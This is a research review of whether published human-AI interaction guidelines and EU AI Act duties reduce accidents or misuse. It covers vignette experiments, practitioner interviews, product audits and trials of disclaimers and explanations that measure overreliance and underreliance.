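# Do human-AI interaction design guidelines reduce accidents or misuse?

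## What are these guidelines, and what would it mean for them to work?

Human-AI interaction guidelines are published advice, and in some places law, on how an AI system should inform and warn its users, explain its output to them and leave them in control. Technology companies write much of this advice for the designers and programmers who build products. A typical guideline recommends a concrete feature, such as a statement of what the system can do, a percentage beside a prediction, a button that reverses an action, or a notice that the voice on the telephone belongs to a machine. This report calls such a feature a *recommended measure*.

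AI systems make mistakes more often and less predictably than ordinary software, and people who do not know this may trust a system when it is wrong or abandon it when it would have helped. The guidelines are meant to correct both tendencies through better design. The advice is sensible, but that does not show that following it reduces crashes, clinical errors or fraud.

### Where the guidelines come from

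Three large companies published guidelines within a few weeks of each other in 2019. The most systematic set came from Microsoft, where Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, boiled down two decades of research and industry advice to 18 short rules. They arranged the rules by the moment at which each one applies:

- **Initially:** make clear what the system can do, and how well it can do it.
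- **During interaction:** time services to suit the user's task, show information relevant to that task, match social norms, and mitigate social biases.
- **When wrong:** make the system easy to call up, dismiss and correct, scale back its services when in doubt, and make clear why it did what it did.
- **Over time:** remember recent interactions, learn from the user's behaviour, update cautiously, invite feedback, convey the consequences of the user's actions, provide global controls, and announce changes.

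How the team chose these rules affects what they can be expected to do. The team began with 168 candidates, grouped them into 35 concepts and threw out those that seemed too vague ("build trust"), too specific to one kind of product, or not particular to AI. Eleven team members then looked for examples of the remaining 20 in 13 products, and cut or merged rules they seldom saw in use. At this stage, a rule about telling the user when to take control was merged into "scope services when in doubt", whose final wording covers uncertainty about the user's goals but not handing over control. Losing that rule matters little for an email filter, but it is arguably the most important one for a car that steers itself part of the time.

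To find out whether the rules were relevant and clear, Amershi and colleagues next asked 49 design practitioners to look for examples of them in 20 popular products, including music recommenders, web search, online shops, fitness trackers and voice assistants. They also had 11 experts review the revised wording. Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, the web page that presents the rules to designers, describes them as "evidence-based best practices". That evidence consists of a synthesis of earlier research and a check that practitioners could recognise and understand each rule. The studies did not measure injuries or fraud, and a mistake by most of the products in the sample would have done the user very little harm. Amershi and colleagues wrote that semi-autonomous vehicles, robot-assisted surgery and financial systems might need specialised guidelines.

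Google PAIR's *People + AI Guidebook* (2019) is longer and guides developers through making a product, from choosing training data to handling errors. PAIR, the company's People + AI Research group, drew on the experience of more than a hundred Google employees, on outside experts and on academic work. Apple's *Machine learning*, a chapter of the design manual for developers on its platforms, divides the subject into what a system takes in from people (feedback, corrections) and what it gives back to them (results, confidence, limitations). Its stated aim is an app that people appreciate. Apple has since added separate guidance on generative AI. In a talk for developers, *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models*, Apple promises features that are "safe, reliable, and delightful", though a designer may well have to trade these goals against one another.

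The European Union's AI Act has turned part of this advice into law. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, companies that provide chatbots, AI agents or avatars must design them so that people learn from the start that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, and anyone who publishes deepfakes in a professional capacity must label them. These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, although the marking requirement doesn't apply to older systems until 2 December. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Microsoft's team had discarded a candidate rule, "Establish that the bot is not human", as too specific to one scenario.

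A second legal duty is *human oversight*, in which a person monitors, approves or can override an AI system. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires it for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, with the stated aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the high-risk rules apply only from December 2027, and from August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

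### What the company guidelines emphasise

*A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2020) sorts the Microsoft, Google and Apple guidelines into a single scheme of 194 statements. About half concern handling errors, collecting and using feedback, or shaping what users expect. Nearly 40% of Microsoft's rules concern expectations and "mental models", meaning users' understanding of how the system works. Google devotes far more of its guidance than the others to training data and the training process. Only Apple has rules on calibration, the initial step in which users help adjust a feature to their own face, voice or habits.

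Wright and colleagues' full list allows a rough sorting of the statements by what each one protects, though they did not sort them this way themselves. The table gives examples from five of their headings.

| Heading | Bears on safety | Bears on convenience |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Weigh the stakes of a situation against the risk of error (Google); understand how serious a mistake's consequences are (Apple) | Give people familiar, easy ways to make corrections (Apple) |
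| Expectations | Help users calibrate their trust (Google); make clear how well the system works (Microsoft) | Demonstrate how to get the best results (Apple) |
| Confidence | Avoid showing results when confidence is low (Apple) | Confirm success (Apple) |
| Feedback | Support efficient correction (Microsoft) | Remember recent interactions (Microsoft); prioritise recent feedback (Apple) |
| Calibration | Secure the information people provide (Apple) | Make calibration quick and easy (Apple) |

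Whether a guideline counts as a safety guideline depends on the product as much as on the rule. Easy correction is a convenience when a phone misspells a word and a safety feature when an infusion pump proposes the wrong dose, so a count of "safety guidelines" would not mean much. Little of the list deals with people who intend harm. Several entries are about securing personal data, which implies that somebody might steal it, but only one of the 194, Google's "Assume subversive use", is plainly about a hostile user.

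### Two meanings of misuse

That gap is easy to overlook because the word "misuse" has two meanings. The older one comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted the ways people deal with automation into four categories. *Use* is choosing to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, so that the operator fails to monitor it properly or lets it bias a decision. *Disuse* is neglecting it, commonly after too many false alarms. Designers and managers commit *abuse* when they automate a task without regard for how this affects the operator's performance.

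In this scheme, neither misuse nor disuse requires anyone to intend harm. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) illustrates misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The paper's example of disuse is paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost some of the benefit.

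In writing on AI policy, by contrast, "misuse" usually means malicious use, such as fraud, harassment or breaking into computers. The EU's new prohibition on AI practices that generate non-consensual sexual images, which the Council of the EU approved in June 2026, targets misuse in this sense. The AI Act's term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" covers both senses. Springlex's *Article 14 Human oversight* reprints the definition alongside the law: any use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. That includes a tired operator who stops checking and, on a plain reading, a fraudster who uses well-known methods.

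Unintended and deliberate misuse need different names because a measure that works on one may do nothing about the other. *Unintended misuse* is using a system beyond its limits, or trusting it too much, without meaning harm. *Deliberate misuse* is using it on purpose to harm or deceive others or to break rules. A notice that an AI system's answers may be wrong is useful to a patient who wants a correct answer. A fraudster writing a fake letter from a bank doesn't care whether it is true, and if the notice also describes where the output tends to go wrong, it helps him improve the letter. An approval step has the same weakness when the approver is the one who intends the misuse.

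Unintended misuse includes two kinds of error, and reducing one can increase the other. *Overreliance* is following a system's output when it is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting the output when it is right. The goal is *appropriate reliance*, which means avoiding both errors. A designer can always reduce overreliance by scaring people away from the system altogether, so a study that measures only one error can make a bad design look good.

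### Five links between advice and harm

A guideline prevents harm only if someone publishes it, designers adopt it, the product follows it, users behave differently as a result, and that change in behaviour reduces the number of people harmed. Microsoft's second rule, "make clear how well the system can do what it can do", is a good example to trace through these steps because nearly all advice in this field includes some version of it. Google PAIR's *Set the right expectations* recommends that designers be open about limitations, especially when the stakes are high, and PatternFly's *AI guidelines*, part of an open-source kit for building interfaces, contain the same advice.

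A guideline can fail as written if it is vague or aims at something other than preventing harm. Under Microsoft's guideline *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do*, designers should help users understand how often the system may make mistakes, but it sets no required level of understanding and no test for it. Microsoft first gives a commercial reason, that people with unrealistic expectations end up disappointed and abandon the product. It then adds that such expectations can cause harm "in some cases", such as when judges put too much trust in software that advises on sentencing. Google PAIR similarly reasons that admitting a prediction may be wrong can lower trust in that prediction but may lead people to use the product more over the long run. This could be true without making the product safer, since more use also means more occasions for something to go wrong.

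Company guidelines don't bind other companies, and often don't bind the company's own teams. Microsoft invites product teams to decide which of the 18 rules to prioritise. A team that chooses the rule about telling users how often the system makes mistakes must first know its error rate for the kinds of people and conditions it will meet after release, and must then be willing to tell customers. Some designers will confuse this rule with its neighbour, "make clear what the system can do". Practitioners in the 2019 study did so, and after Amershi and colleagues reworded both rules, five of the 11 experts still found them hard to tell apart. Wright and colleagues judged many of the company guidelines to be aspirational, and called for research on how closely the companies follow them.

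A team can sincerely adopt the rule that a system should help users understand how often it makes mistakes, yet build something that satisfies only the letter of the rule. One participant in the study by Amershi and colleagues rated a music service's phrase "we think you'll like" as a clear application of the rule. The phrase hints at uncertainty but doesn't help anybody understand how often the system is wrong. Microsoft's *SimCam*, an entry in the company's library of examples, describes a home security camera as following the rule because the maker put performance information on the product page, though Microsoft recommends finer-grained figures. A shopper may read that page, but the family who live with the camera probably won't. Another entry, *Contoso*, describes a hypothetical writing tool that flags numbers and dates in generated text to remind the user to check them. This puts the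 warning where an error is likely, but the tool would not flag a false statement with no number in it.

**Behaviour.** A user may read a product's clearly stated error rate and, quite rationally, act no differently. Suppose an assistant is right in 90 cases out of 100 and the user, working alone, would be right in 80. If the user can't tell the good answers from the bad, the best policy is to accept all of them, including the ten errors. An accurate average helps people decide whether to use a system at all, but to catch a particular error they need some sign that the answer in front of them may be wrong. Microsoft's *Pattern 2D*, one of four design patterns the company offers for carrying out the rule, comes closer to this because it alerts the user to known or expected performance problems. Such an alert still depends on the designer having foreseen the problem and on the user having the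 time, knowledge and authority to act on it.

**Harm.** Even a real change in behaviour may not reduce harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and that a new warning leads users to reject 30 more of the wrong ones and 60 more of the right ones. Overreliance has fallen and underreliance has risen. Whether anybody is better off depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, and on whether the decision the user made instead was any better. If the 30 errors would have killed patients and the 60 needless rejections each wasted a few minutes, the warning is clearly worthwhile. It would be dangerous if the needless rejections killed patients and the errors would only have wasted a few minutes.

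Losses at each step multiply. If designers adopt a published rule in half of the relevant products, half of those products implement it properly, half of their users then act differently, and half of those changed actions avert a harm, the rule prevents one in sixteen of the harms it was meant to prevent. These fractions are arbitrary, but they show how a rule could partly succeed at every step and still have an effect too small to show up clearly in accident figures. Users' approval of a design is not one of these steps, because people may ignore a warning they like or resent an alarm that saves their lives.

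### What would count as evidence

A *harm outcome* is the event that ultimately matters, such as a crash, an injury, a death or a completed fraud. Harm outcomes are mostly rare and take a long time to collect, so researchers often measure a *proxy outcome*, which is something easier to measure that they take to stand for harm, such as a trust rating, the number of errors on a test or the share of alerts that people missed. Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries*, reviewed research from fields in which a failure can kill and found that even there the most common measures were subjective ones such as users' perceptions, trust and attitudes. Proxies differ in quality. A missed alert in a working hospital is closely linked to patient injury, whereas a user's statement that they trust the software is a much less direct measure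 of harm, and higher trust in a faulty system would be a bad result.

Showing that the design caused the difference is a separate difficulty. Hospitals whose software displays its confidence might record fewer drug errors than other hospitals, but they might also be richer, with more nurses per patient and newer equipment, and any of these could account for the result. This problem is called *confounding*. A third factor goes along with the design and also affects the outcome, so its effect can be mistaken for the design's. Researchers can adjust only for the factors they know about and have measured.

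The standard remedy is a *randomised trial*, in which researchers assign people or groups to conditions by chance. With enough participants, the richer hospitals and more careful doctors will be spread about equally across the conditions, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the condition. But randomisation doesn't fix a poor outcome measure. An experiment can randomise its volunteers properly and still count only their mistakes in an online quiz. A national register of road deaths records the outcome that matters, but doesn't show whether the design of the car, the age of the driver or the choice of road made the difference.

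## Have the guidelines been tested, and do designers follow them?

Microsoft tested its 18 guidelines with 49 practitioners using a variant of *heuristic evaluation*, in which a few people with design experience check an interface for breaches of a list of usability rules. Amershi and colleagues gave each practitioner one feature of a familiar product, such as an online shop's recommendations, and a week to look for examples of it following or violating each guideline. After the team dealt with duplicates and misunderstandings, 785 judgements remained: 313 examples of a guideline being followed, 277 violations, 89 cases in between, and 106 statements that a guideline did not apply.

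These figures don't show that following a guideline helps anyone. One practitioner recorded a violation because a navigation app didn't indicate how accurate its arrival times were, and this counts the same whether or not a bad estimate caused any driver trouble. The counts also don't measure how often products break the guidelines, since participants chose which examples to report and could earn up to $20 extra by supplying screenshots of them.

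The counts do give a rough picture of practice around the time Microsoft published its guidelines. Practitioners found far more applications than violations of the rules on stating what a system can do, showing relevant information and remembering recent interactions. They found more violations than applications of the rules on stating how well the system works, explaining why it did something, and letting users control its behaviour overall. These neglected rules are among those most likely to help a user notice an error or limit its effects. Amershi and colleagues point out that a company may have good reason not to explain its system's behaviour, since web page owners could manipulate a search engine's rankings more easily if it explained them.

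### Eighteen experiments on imaginary office software

Testing how a guideline affects users requires comparing products that follow it with products that don't. Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*, ran 18 such experiments, one for each Microsoft guideline. Three of the four authors worked at Microsoft, and two of them had helped write the guidelines.

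Each experiment used short written descriptions of two fictional office products with the randomly assigned names Kelso and Ione. One product applied the guideline, the other violated it, and the descriptions otherwise matched. In the experiment on "make clear what the system can do", for instance, both products had a coach that comments while the user rehearses a presentation. One displayed a list of what it would comment on, such as speaking speed and filler words, while the other gave only a statement that it would help improve the user's style. Every participant read both descriptions in random order and rated each product right after reading about it.

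The researchers also varied how well the AI performed. Some participants read that both products made occasional mistakes but worked well most of the time, and others read that both only sometimes worked well. Each person saw both levels of compliance but only one of the two levels of performance. This 2 × 2 design let the researchers test whether following a guideline makes up for poor performance.

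Participants rated each product on 13 seven-point scales. Five were about feelings, such as being in control or uncertain. Four were about trust, including whether the product seemed reliable and whether the participant expected it to cause harm. The other four covered usefulness, performance, intention to use the product and willingness to recommend it. At the end, participants said which product they would prefer to use and why.

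Li and colleagues recruited 1,300 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They discarded two of the experiments, for reasons explained below, and then the answers of people who failed an attention check, which left 1,043 people. For each rating, they estimated how much of the variation in people's answers came from whether the product followed the guideline. They called a share below 2% unsubstantiated, from 2% up to 13% small, from 13% up to 26% medium, and anything higher large.

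Across the 16 remaining experiments, 87% of participants preferred the product that applied the guideline. The table shows half of the experiments, including those with the most dissent.

| Guideline | Product that applied it | Product that violated it | Preferred applied / violated | Effect of applying it on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make clear why the system did what it did | Offered an explanation of the charts it recommended | Offered none | 64 / 1 | Medium for trust (14%) |
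| Mitigate social biases | Image search for chief executives and doctors showed people of different genders and skin tones | Same search showed no women or people of colour | 64 / 4 | Large for trust (30%) |
| Scope services when in doubt | Listed possible words when unsure what the user was typing | Filled in its best guess | 62 / 4 | Medium for feeling in control (20%), small for trust (9%) |
| Support efficient correction | Let the user adjust a suggested slide layout | Did not | 56 / 4 | Large for feeling in control (32%) |
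| Make clear what the system can do | Listed what the presentation coach would comment on | Promised a better style | 55 / 9 | Three small effects, none statistically significant |
| Time services based on context | Held back email notifications when the user was busy | Showed them as they arrived | 55 / 13 | Medium for feeling in control (16%) |
| Match relevant social norms | "Consider using…" | "You made a mistake. Replace with…" | 51 / 18 | Small for feeling secure and for not feeling inadequate |
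| Show contextually relevant information | Defined acronyms as the user's workplace uses them | Showed a standard dictionary list | 40 / 26 | None substantiated |

Some of the lopsided results are unsurprising. The experiment on correction compared a slide editor that lets people change a layout with one that doesn't, and being able to change it had no drawback for the user. Real features take up screen space and attention, and designers usually have to give something up to provide them. The participants also viewed AI more favourably than the American public does, and 82% of them supported developing it.

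The people who preferred a violation are in some ways more informative. Several disliked the idea of software tracking their activity to tailor itself to them. Of the 18 who chose the blunt writing assistant, 13 liked its tone, and one said that its confidence "makes me trust it more than I trust myself". Such trust is likely to lead to overreliance, and here it came from the violation. In the experiment on global controls, by contrast, one participant liked the email program without the extra setting. It came with no promise that important messages would be sorted correctly, so this person expected it to fail and would watch it more closely. These are single remarks about imaginary software, but they suggest that a product people like less may sometimes keep them more alert.

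The explanation experiment raises the same worry on a larger scale. The vignette said that an explanation was available but didn't give one. Nearly everybody preferred that product, and trust in it rose by a medium amount, although participants had learnt nothing that would help them judge whether a recommended chart was right. Li and colleagues call this a potential pitfall, since people may trust a system just because it offers an explanation.

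Only one of the 13 ratings asked directly about harm. For at least eight of the 16 guidelines, including the one on explanations, following the guideline made no substantiated difference to how harmful participants expected the product to be. This is limited evidence about harm, because few people would expect a product such as a slide editor to injure them. The researchers deliberately chose products with moderate stakes. They left out self-driving cars and healthcare because, they argued, such systems can cause extreme harm and should be evaluated by experts, not consumers. This was reasonable for a survey of the public, but it excluded the settings where design is most likely to affect accidents.

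The comparison of good and poor AI performance found little evidence that the guidelines soften the effect of a poor system, although guidelines matter most when a system errs. Only the guideline on learning from the user's behaviour did so by a substantiated amount, and its effects on feeling secure and on intention to use the product were about 3%. Li and colleagues suspect that a sentence saying the software "sometimes worked well" didn't convey what it is like to put up with its mistakes.

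The most serious limitation of the experiments is that nobody used a working system, so no participant could overlook an error, ignore a warning or accept a bad suggestion out of haste. Li and colleagues cite research from other fields in which answers to vignettes predicted people's behaviour, and acknowledge that it would be useful to prove the same for interaction with computers. Until somebody does, their results mainly support the claim that people like designs that follow the guidelines.

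### The two experiments that failed

Li and colleagues excluded the experiments on guideline 2, "make clear how well the system can do what it can do", and guideline 16, "convey the consequences of user actions", because both failed a *manipulation check*, a test of whether participants noticed the difference being studied. These two guidelines are among the most relevant to safety. People need to know how often a system fails to decide when to check it, and they need to know what a click will lead to before they can meaningfully approve it.

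For guideline 2, the product that followed the guideline introduced its slide designs with "Here are designs you might like", and the product that broke it used "Here are designs you will like". Of the 60 people who passed the attention check, 22 could not tell the descriptions apart, and another 20 noticed the different word but didn't take it as a sign of how well the product worked. The hint therefore didn't work for about 70% of them, though a practitioner in Microsoft's earlier study had been satisfied with a similar one, the music service's "we think you'll like". The experiment failed as a test of the guideline, but it is decent evidence against one common way of following it.

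The experiment on guideline 16 failed for a different reason. One product displayed a message when the user clicked "like" or "dislike", and in the other the button briefly changed colour. Most participants saw the colour change as feedback too, so the product meant to violate the guideline partly followed it. Of the 62 participants, 17 disliked the message and preferred the colour change.

A pilot study with five people per vignette had revealed neither problem. Product teams often test a design on about that many people, so they could easily miss that most users fail to notice a warning.

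### Which users the averages leave out

An average rating can hide people for whom a guideline does nothing. *Measuring User Experience Inclusivity in Human-AI Interaction via Five User Problem-Solving Styles* (Anderson, Noa Guevara and colleagues) returns to the same experiments and groups 1,016 of the participants by their answers to a questionnaire. The questions covered attitude to risk, confidence with computers, reasons for using technology, how much information people gather before they act, and whether they learn step by step or by tinkering. An earlier version of the analysis, *Human-AI Interaction for Diverse Humans* (Anderson, Li and colleagues, 2021), calls these differences "cognitive styles".

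The paper covers attitude to risk in the most detail. In each experiment, the researchers split participants at the midpoint into a more risk-averse half and a more risk-tolerant half, then checked whether each half gave higher ratings when the product followed the guideline. Sixteen experiments with ten ratings each gave 160 comparisons. Ratings rose in both halves in 75 comparisons, in neither half in 44, in only the risk-tolerant half in 27, and in only the risk-averse half in 13. In the remaining comparison, the risk-tolerant half gave a lower rating to the product that followed the guideline.

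Risk-averse users rarely benefited when a product learnt from their data. The email program that held back notifications was typical. Risk-tolerant people rated it higher on nine of the ten scales, but risk-averse people did so on only four. Some risk-averse people were worried about privacy, and others doubted that the program could judge when they were busy. Gains were most widespread in the experiments on guidelines that gave people more control. One risk-averse participant rejected the tailored list of acronyms because, once the software had narrowed down the choice, "I would be more likely to miss mistakes". This is a fair description of overreliance, but a designer might dismiss it as resistance to change.

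These patterns are only suggestive. A gain counted when it was statistically significant within one half of the sample, and each half had between 26 and 37 people. Two groups with similar experiences could therefore differ by chance in whether their gain counted. The experiments also contained no errors for participants to catch, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the cautious participants would have caught more.

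### What practitioners do with the advice

The most detailed account of how designers use such guidelines is *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines* (Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2023). It is based on interviews with 31 designers, researchers and product managers from 14 organisations about Google's *People + AI Guidebook*. The participants' products included tools for medical diagnosis, fraud detection and screening job applicants.

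Many of them used the guidebook for something other than designing a product. They taught themselves from it, based talks to colleagues on it, and drew on it for their own guidelines, which 11 of the 23 teams had written. It also helped in arguments. One product manager explained that a recommendation carries more weight when tied to a published principle than when it looks like personal taste. The guidebook influenced their work in these ways, but these uses are several steps removed from a change in what users see.

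Most participants recalled product decisions that the guidebook had affected. A design lead who worked on risky healthcare systems described giving users plenty of feedback, explanations and controls when the AI's confidence was low and users didn't know the system well. But the advice often arrived late. Most participants learnt of problems during testing or after launch, when changes are expensive. One designer's team had launched image-classification features without good ways for users to report trouble, and was still working on controls to help people avoid harmful experiences. Another participant had tried to add explanations to a product and faced the question of whether they belonged in the first release. A third said that projects often came with machine learning already built in, which left little chance to ask whether to use it.

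Participants generally believed that the guidebook had improved their products, but several found the improvement hard to measure. They mentioned adoption, satisfaction, engagement, task completion rates and how long tasks took. All of these can improve while harm stays the same or grows. If doctors adopt a medical tool quickly, enjoy using it and finish tasks sooner, the tool may be excellent, or the doctors may have stopped checking its advice. By problems of "trust", participants likewise meant users trusting the product too little. Companies notice underreliance quickly because people stop using the product, but they can mistake overreliance for success until something goes wrong.

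The interviews can't show how common any of this is. Yildirim and colleagues recruited only people who already used the guidebook, and more than half of them worked at Google, which published it. They note that such people may be unusually keen on guidelines. The researchers were also at Google when they did the research, two had worked on industry guidelines, and Google's legal department helped review the paper. Designers who had read the guidebook and dropped it, or had never heard of it, would probably have given a less favorable account.

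An experiment avoids this problem because the researchers decide who sees the advice. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer, and to decide what to do in 11 awkward situations. One resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed cars to cut emissions only during official tests. Roughly half the participants, chosen at random, read a short version of the code with a link to the full text. The rest read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

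The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, for students or professionals. For the students, the researchers could tell who had opened the full code or spent at least half a minute on the background page, and the result did not change when they excluded the others.

The experiment compared 49 professionals who had seen the code with 56 who had not, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect and doesn't show that written advice never affects developers. In one dilemma about intellectual property, 35 of the 49 chose the first option, against 28 of the 56. The difference was not significant once the researchers allowed for the number of tests they ran, but a gap that size doesn't demonstrate that the code had no effect. The comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered at the company, which would shrink any difference between the groups. McNamara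 and colleagues cite earlier experiments in other fields, several of which found fewer unethical decisions among people who had a code, while others found no effect.

Design guidelines are also more concrete than a code of ethics. "Make it easy to dismiss or ignore undesired AI system services" is close to a specification, whereas a developer can't tell from a general duty to avoid harm whether a particular button is needed. Concrete advice may well be easier to follow. The experiment is better evidence that professionals don't always act on a sensible document they have read.

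Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when the researchers asked about news stories, and none of them was willing to write software that cheats a test. Students who didn't mention it were more willing. The students weren't randomly assigned to follow the news, so those who did may have been more scrupulous to begin with. Even so, developers may learn more from a well-known disaster than from a list of principles.

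### Checking products against the guidelines

No regulator checks whether products follow voluntary design guidelines, as one may under a chatbot law, so researchers have done so, and several published their checks in 2026. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, assessed nine AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks for a user, against 14 principles drawn from 106 research papers. The agents followed the principles unevenly. One principle is that users should always have an explicit way to override an agent or adjust how much it does on its own. This partly restores the rule about telling users when to take control, which Microsoft's team lost in 2019 when merging its guidelines.

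Not all the principles are as clearly related to safety. Zhu and colleagues advise designers to prioritise consistent behaviour over accuracy, because people can adapt to predictable errors but not to random ones. This may be right for a writing assistant, and for a user who has had time to learn how the system behaves, but a patient given the wrong dose because of a predictable error cannot adapt to it. The paper also presents better interaction partly as a way to overcome the limited adoption of agents, but making an agent easier to adopt doesn't necessarily make it less likely to do damage.

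The other checks are narrower. For *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), 24 specialists at eBay rated how 12 AI products and features, including four of eBay's own, collect user feedback. They used 11 criteria, such as whether people can find where to comment, so the exercise was in effect a detailed check of Microsoft's guideline on encouraging feedback. In *Guidelines for Designing AI Technologies to Support Adult Learning* (2026), four people scored a set of educational tools against the paper's new guidelines. The tools did well on applying the science of learning and badly on building a community among learners.

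In each case, the researchers measured products against a list they had just drawn up. The products' designers could not have followed advice that didn't yet exist, so the scores measure how closely the products happened to match it. The same is true of the 277 violations in Microsoft's study. To learn whether publication made any difference, someone would have to repeat that study on the same kinds of product, with the same instructions, and check whether designers now followed the neglected rules more often. Even then, any improvement could have other causes, since companies copy each other and laws change.

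None of these audits compares a product's score with injuries, fraud or other harm. No published study seems to do so for a general set of human-AI guidelines, though one may have been missed because research on the subject is scattered across many fields. Such a comparison could be confounded, since a company that works hard to follow guidelines probably also tests its models more carefully and answers complaints faster.

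### Does earlier research make a direct test unnecessary?

Defenders of the guidelines can reply that each one already rests on research. Li and colleagues write that "the question at hand is not whether the guidelines are effective", because earlier studies had provided evidence on each of them. They studied only how each guideline affects users' perceptions. Yildirim and colleagues similarly refer to a large body of work showing that the guidelines are effective.

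Eight of the 18 guidelines correspond to principles that the computer scientist Eric Horvitz published in 1999, and researchers have studied topics such as explanations and personalisation for decades. Some guidelines hardly need a randomised trial. For example, if software covers half the screen with unwanted suggestions, a button that removes them will help.

But the research base is less solid than the reply implies. Amershi and colleagues collected their 168 candidate rules from scholarly papers, existing industry guidelines and products, and recent public articles and editorials. They found the most up-to-date advice in the industry material. A rule that several companies recommend may be wise, but their agreement doesn't test it, and it is weaker evidence if they have read one another's guidelines. Yildirim and colleagues also cited a paper by Li and colleagues as research that validates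 the guidelines, although Li and colleagues had said that they were not trying to validate them further.

Li and colleagues conclude that their results support the effectiveness of the guidelines, by which they mean that people had a better impression of the products. A study can establish this without showing that anyone makes fewer mistakes, and a finding of fewer mistakes in one setting may not apply to another. Amershi and colleagues cite work suggesting that explanations matter less for music or film recommendations than for medical and financial advice. A guideline such as "make clear why the system did what it did" also covers thousands of possible designs, so evidence for one design is not evidence for the rest.

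Li and colleagues give explanations as their example of a guideline with an extensive literature. They also cite studies in which explanations led people to rely too heavily on an AI system, or left the person and the system performing poorly together.

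## Do explanations, confidence displays and disclaimers stop people following wrong advice?

Guidelines recommend explanations, confidence displays and disclaimers more often than almost any other measure, and researchers have tested all three in controlled experiments. Participants usually answer questions with advice from an AI system that is sometimes wrong, and researchers randomly assign them to receive the advice alone or with an added measure. Because the researchers know the correct answers, they can count both overreliance on wrong advice and underreliance on right advice.

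In some experiments, participants answer alone, then see the advice and can change their answer, so researchers can tell whether the advice influenced them. In others, participants see the advice with the question and researchers count how often they agree with it, which includes people who would have given the same answer anyway. Both measures are closer to harm than the ratings of imaginary office software in Li and colleagues' study, because they record what people do. They are still proxy outcomes, because a participant who follows bad advice loses a few cents at most.

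### How a warning can reduce overreliance and increase mistakes

Suppose an AI system is right on 80 of 100 questions. Without a disclaimer, people follow 90% of its right advice and 70% of its wrong advice. With a disclaimer, they follow 75% of the right advice and 55% of the wrong advice. People who reject the advice work out the answer themselves and are correct half the time, sometimes reaching the same answer as the AI.

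| Correct answers out of 100 | No disclaimer | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 72 | 60 |
| Rejected right advice, still correct | 4 | 10 |
| Followed wrong advice | 0 | 0 |
| Rejected wrong advice, correct | 3 | 4.5 |
| **Total** | **79** | **74.5** |

With the disclaimer, people follow wrong advice 11 times instead of 14, but their correct answers fall from 79 to 74.5. A researcher who counted only overreliance would miss that fall and call the disclaimer a success. Correct answers fall because the disclaimer makes people equally less likely to follow right and wrong advice, and there is four times as much right advice.

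The result depends on how often the system is wrong. If it were right on only 50 of the 100 questions, the same change in behaviour would leave the total at 55 with or without the disclaimer. Several of the best-known experiments use advice that is wrong about half the time. This gives researchers plenty of errors to study but hides much of the accuracy people lose when they become warier of correct advice. The total also counts every mistake equally, although real mistakes are seldom equally serious.

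### A plain disclaimer and two subtler measures

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared three measures in an experiment with 400 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person answered two difficult reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered alone, then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. The advice on the LSAT questions was right half the time.

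One group saw the plain advice. A second saw the same disclaimer added to every answer, asking them to verify the information. A third saw *uncertainty highlighting*, which marked in red or pink the words that the model had generated with low probability. The fourth saw an *implicit answer*, which argued for an answer without stating it, so participants had to infer it. The table shows what people did on the LSAT questions when their first answer differed from the advice.

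| Version of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertainty highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

A ratio of 1 means people followed right and wrong advice equally often, so a higher ratio means more appropriate reliance. Highlighting and implicit answers clearly reduced overreliance. People also seemed to follow right advice less often, but these drops were not statistically significant. Only the disclaimer improved the ratio significantly.

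There is little evidence that a one-sentence disclaimer works better than more elaborate designs. Bo and colleagues tested each of the three measures on the LSAT questions and under three ways of scoring the bean estimates, which makes twelve tests of the ratio. The only significant improvement was the disclaimer's LSAT result, with a p-value of 0.04, and one such result in twelve is close to what chance would produce. The groups also did not differ significantly in how many LSAT questions they finally got right.

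The bean task shows that a measure can discourage people from using advice at all. The implicit answer left out the last step of the calculation. If any movement towards the advice counts as following it, people followed 57% of the bad advice instead of 85%, but also 67% of the good advice instead of 91%. Many of them apparently didn't think the calculation was worth doing.

Highlighting low-probability words may do little to help readers judge whether an answer is right, since a model can give a word a low probability when several others would have done just as well. Participants learnt that the colours meant "uncertain" but not how the researchers had chosen the words. They rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than the plain advice. They also became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting highlighted advice than after deciding correctly.

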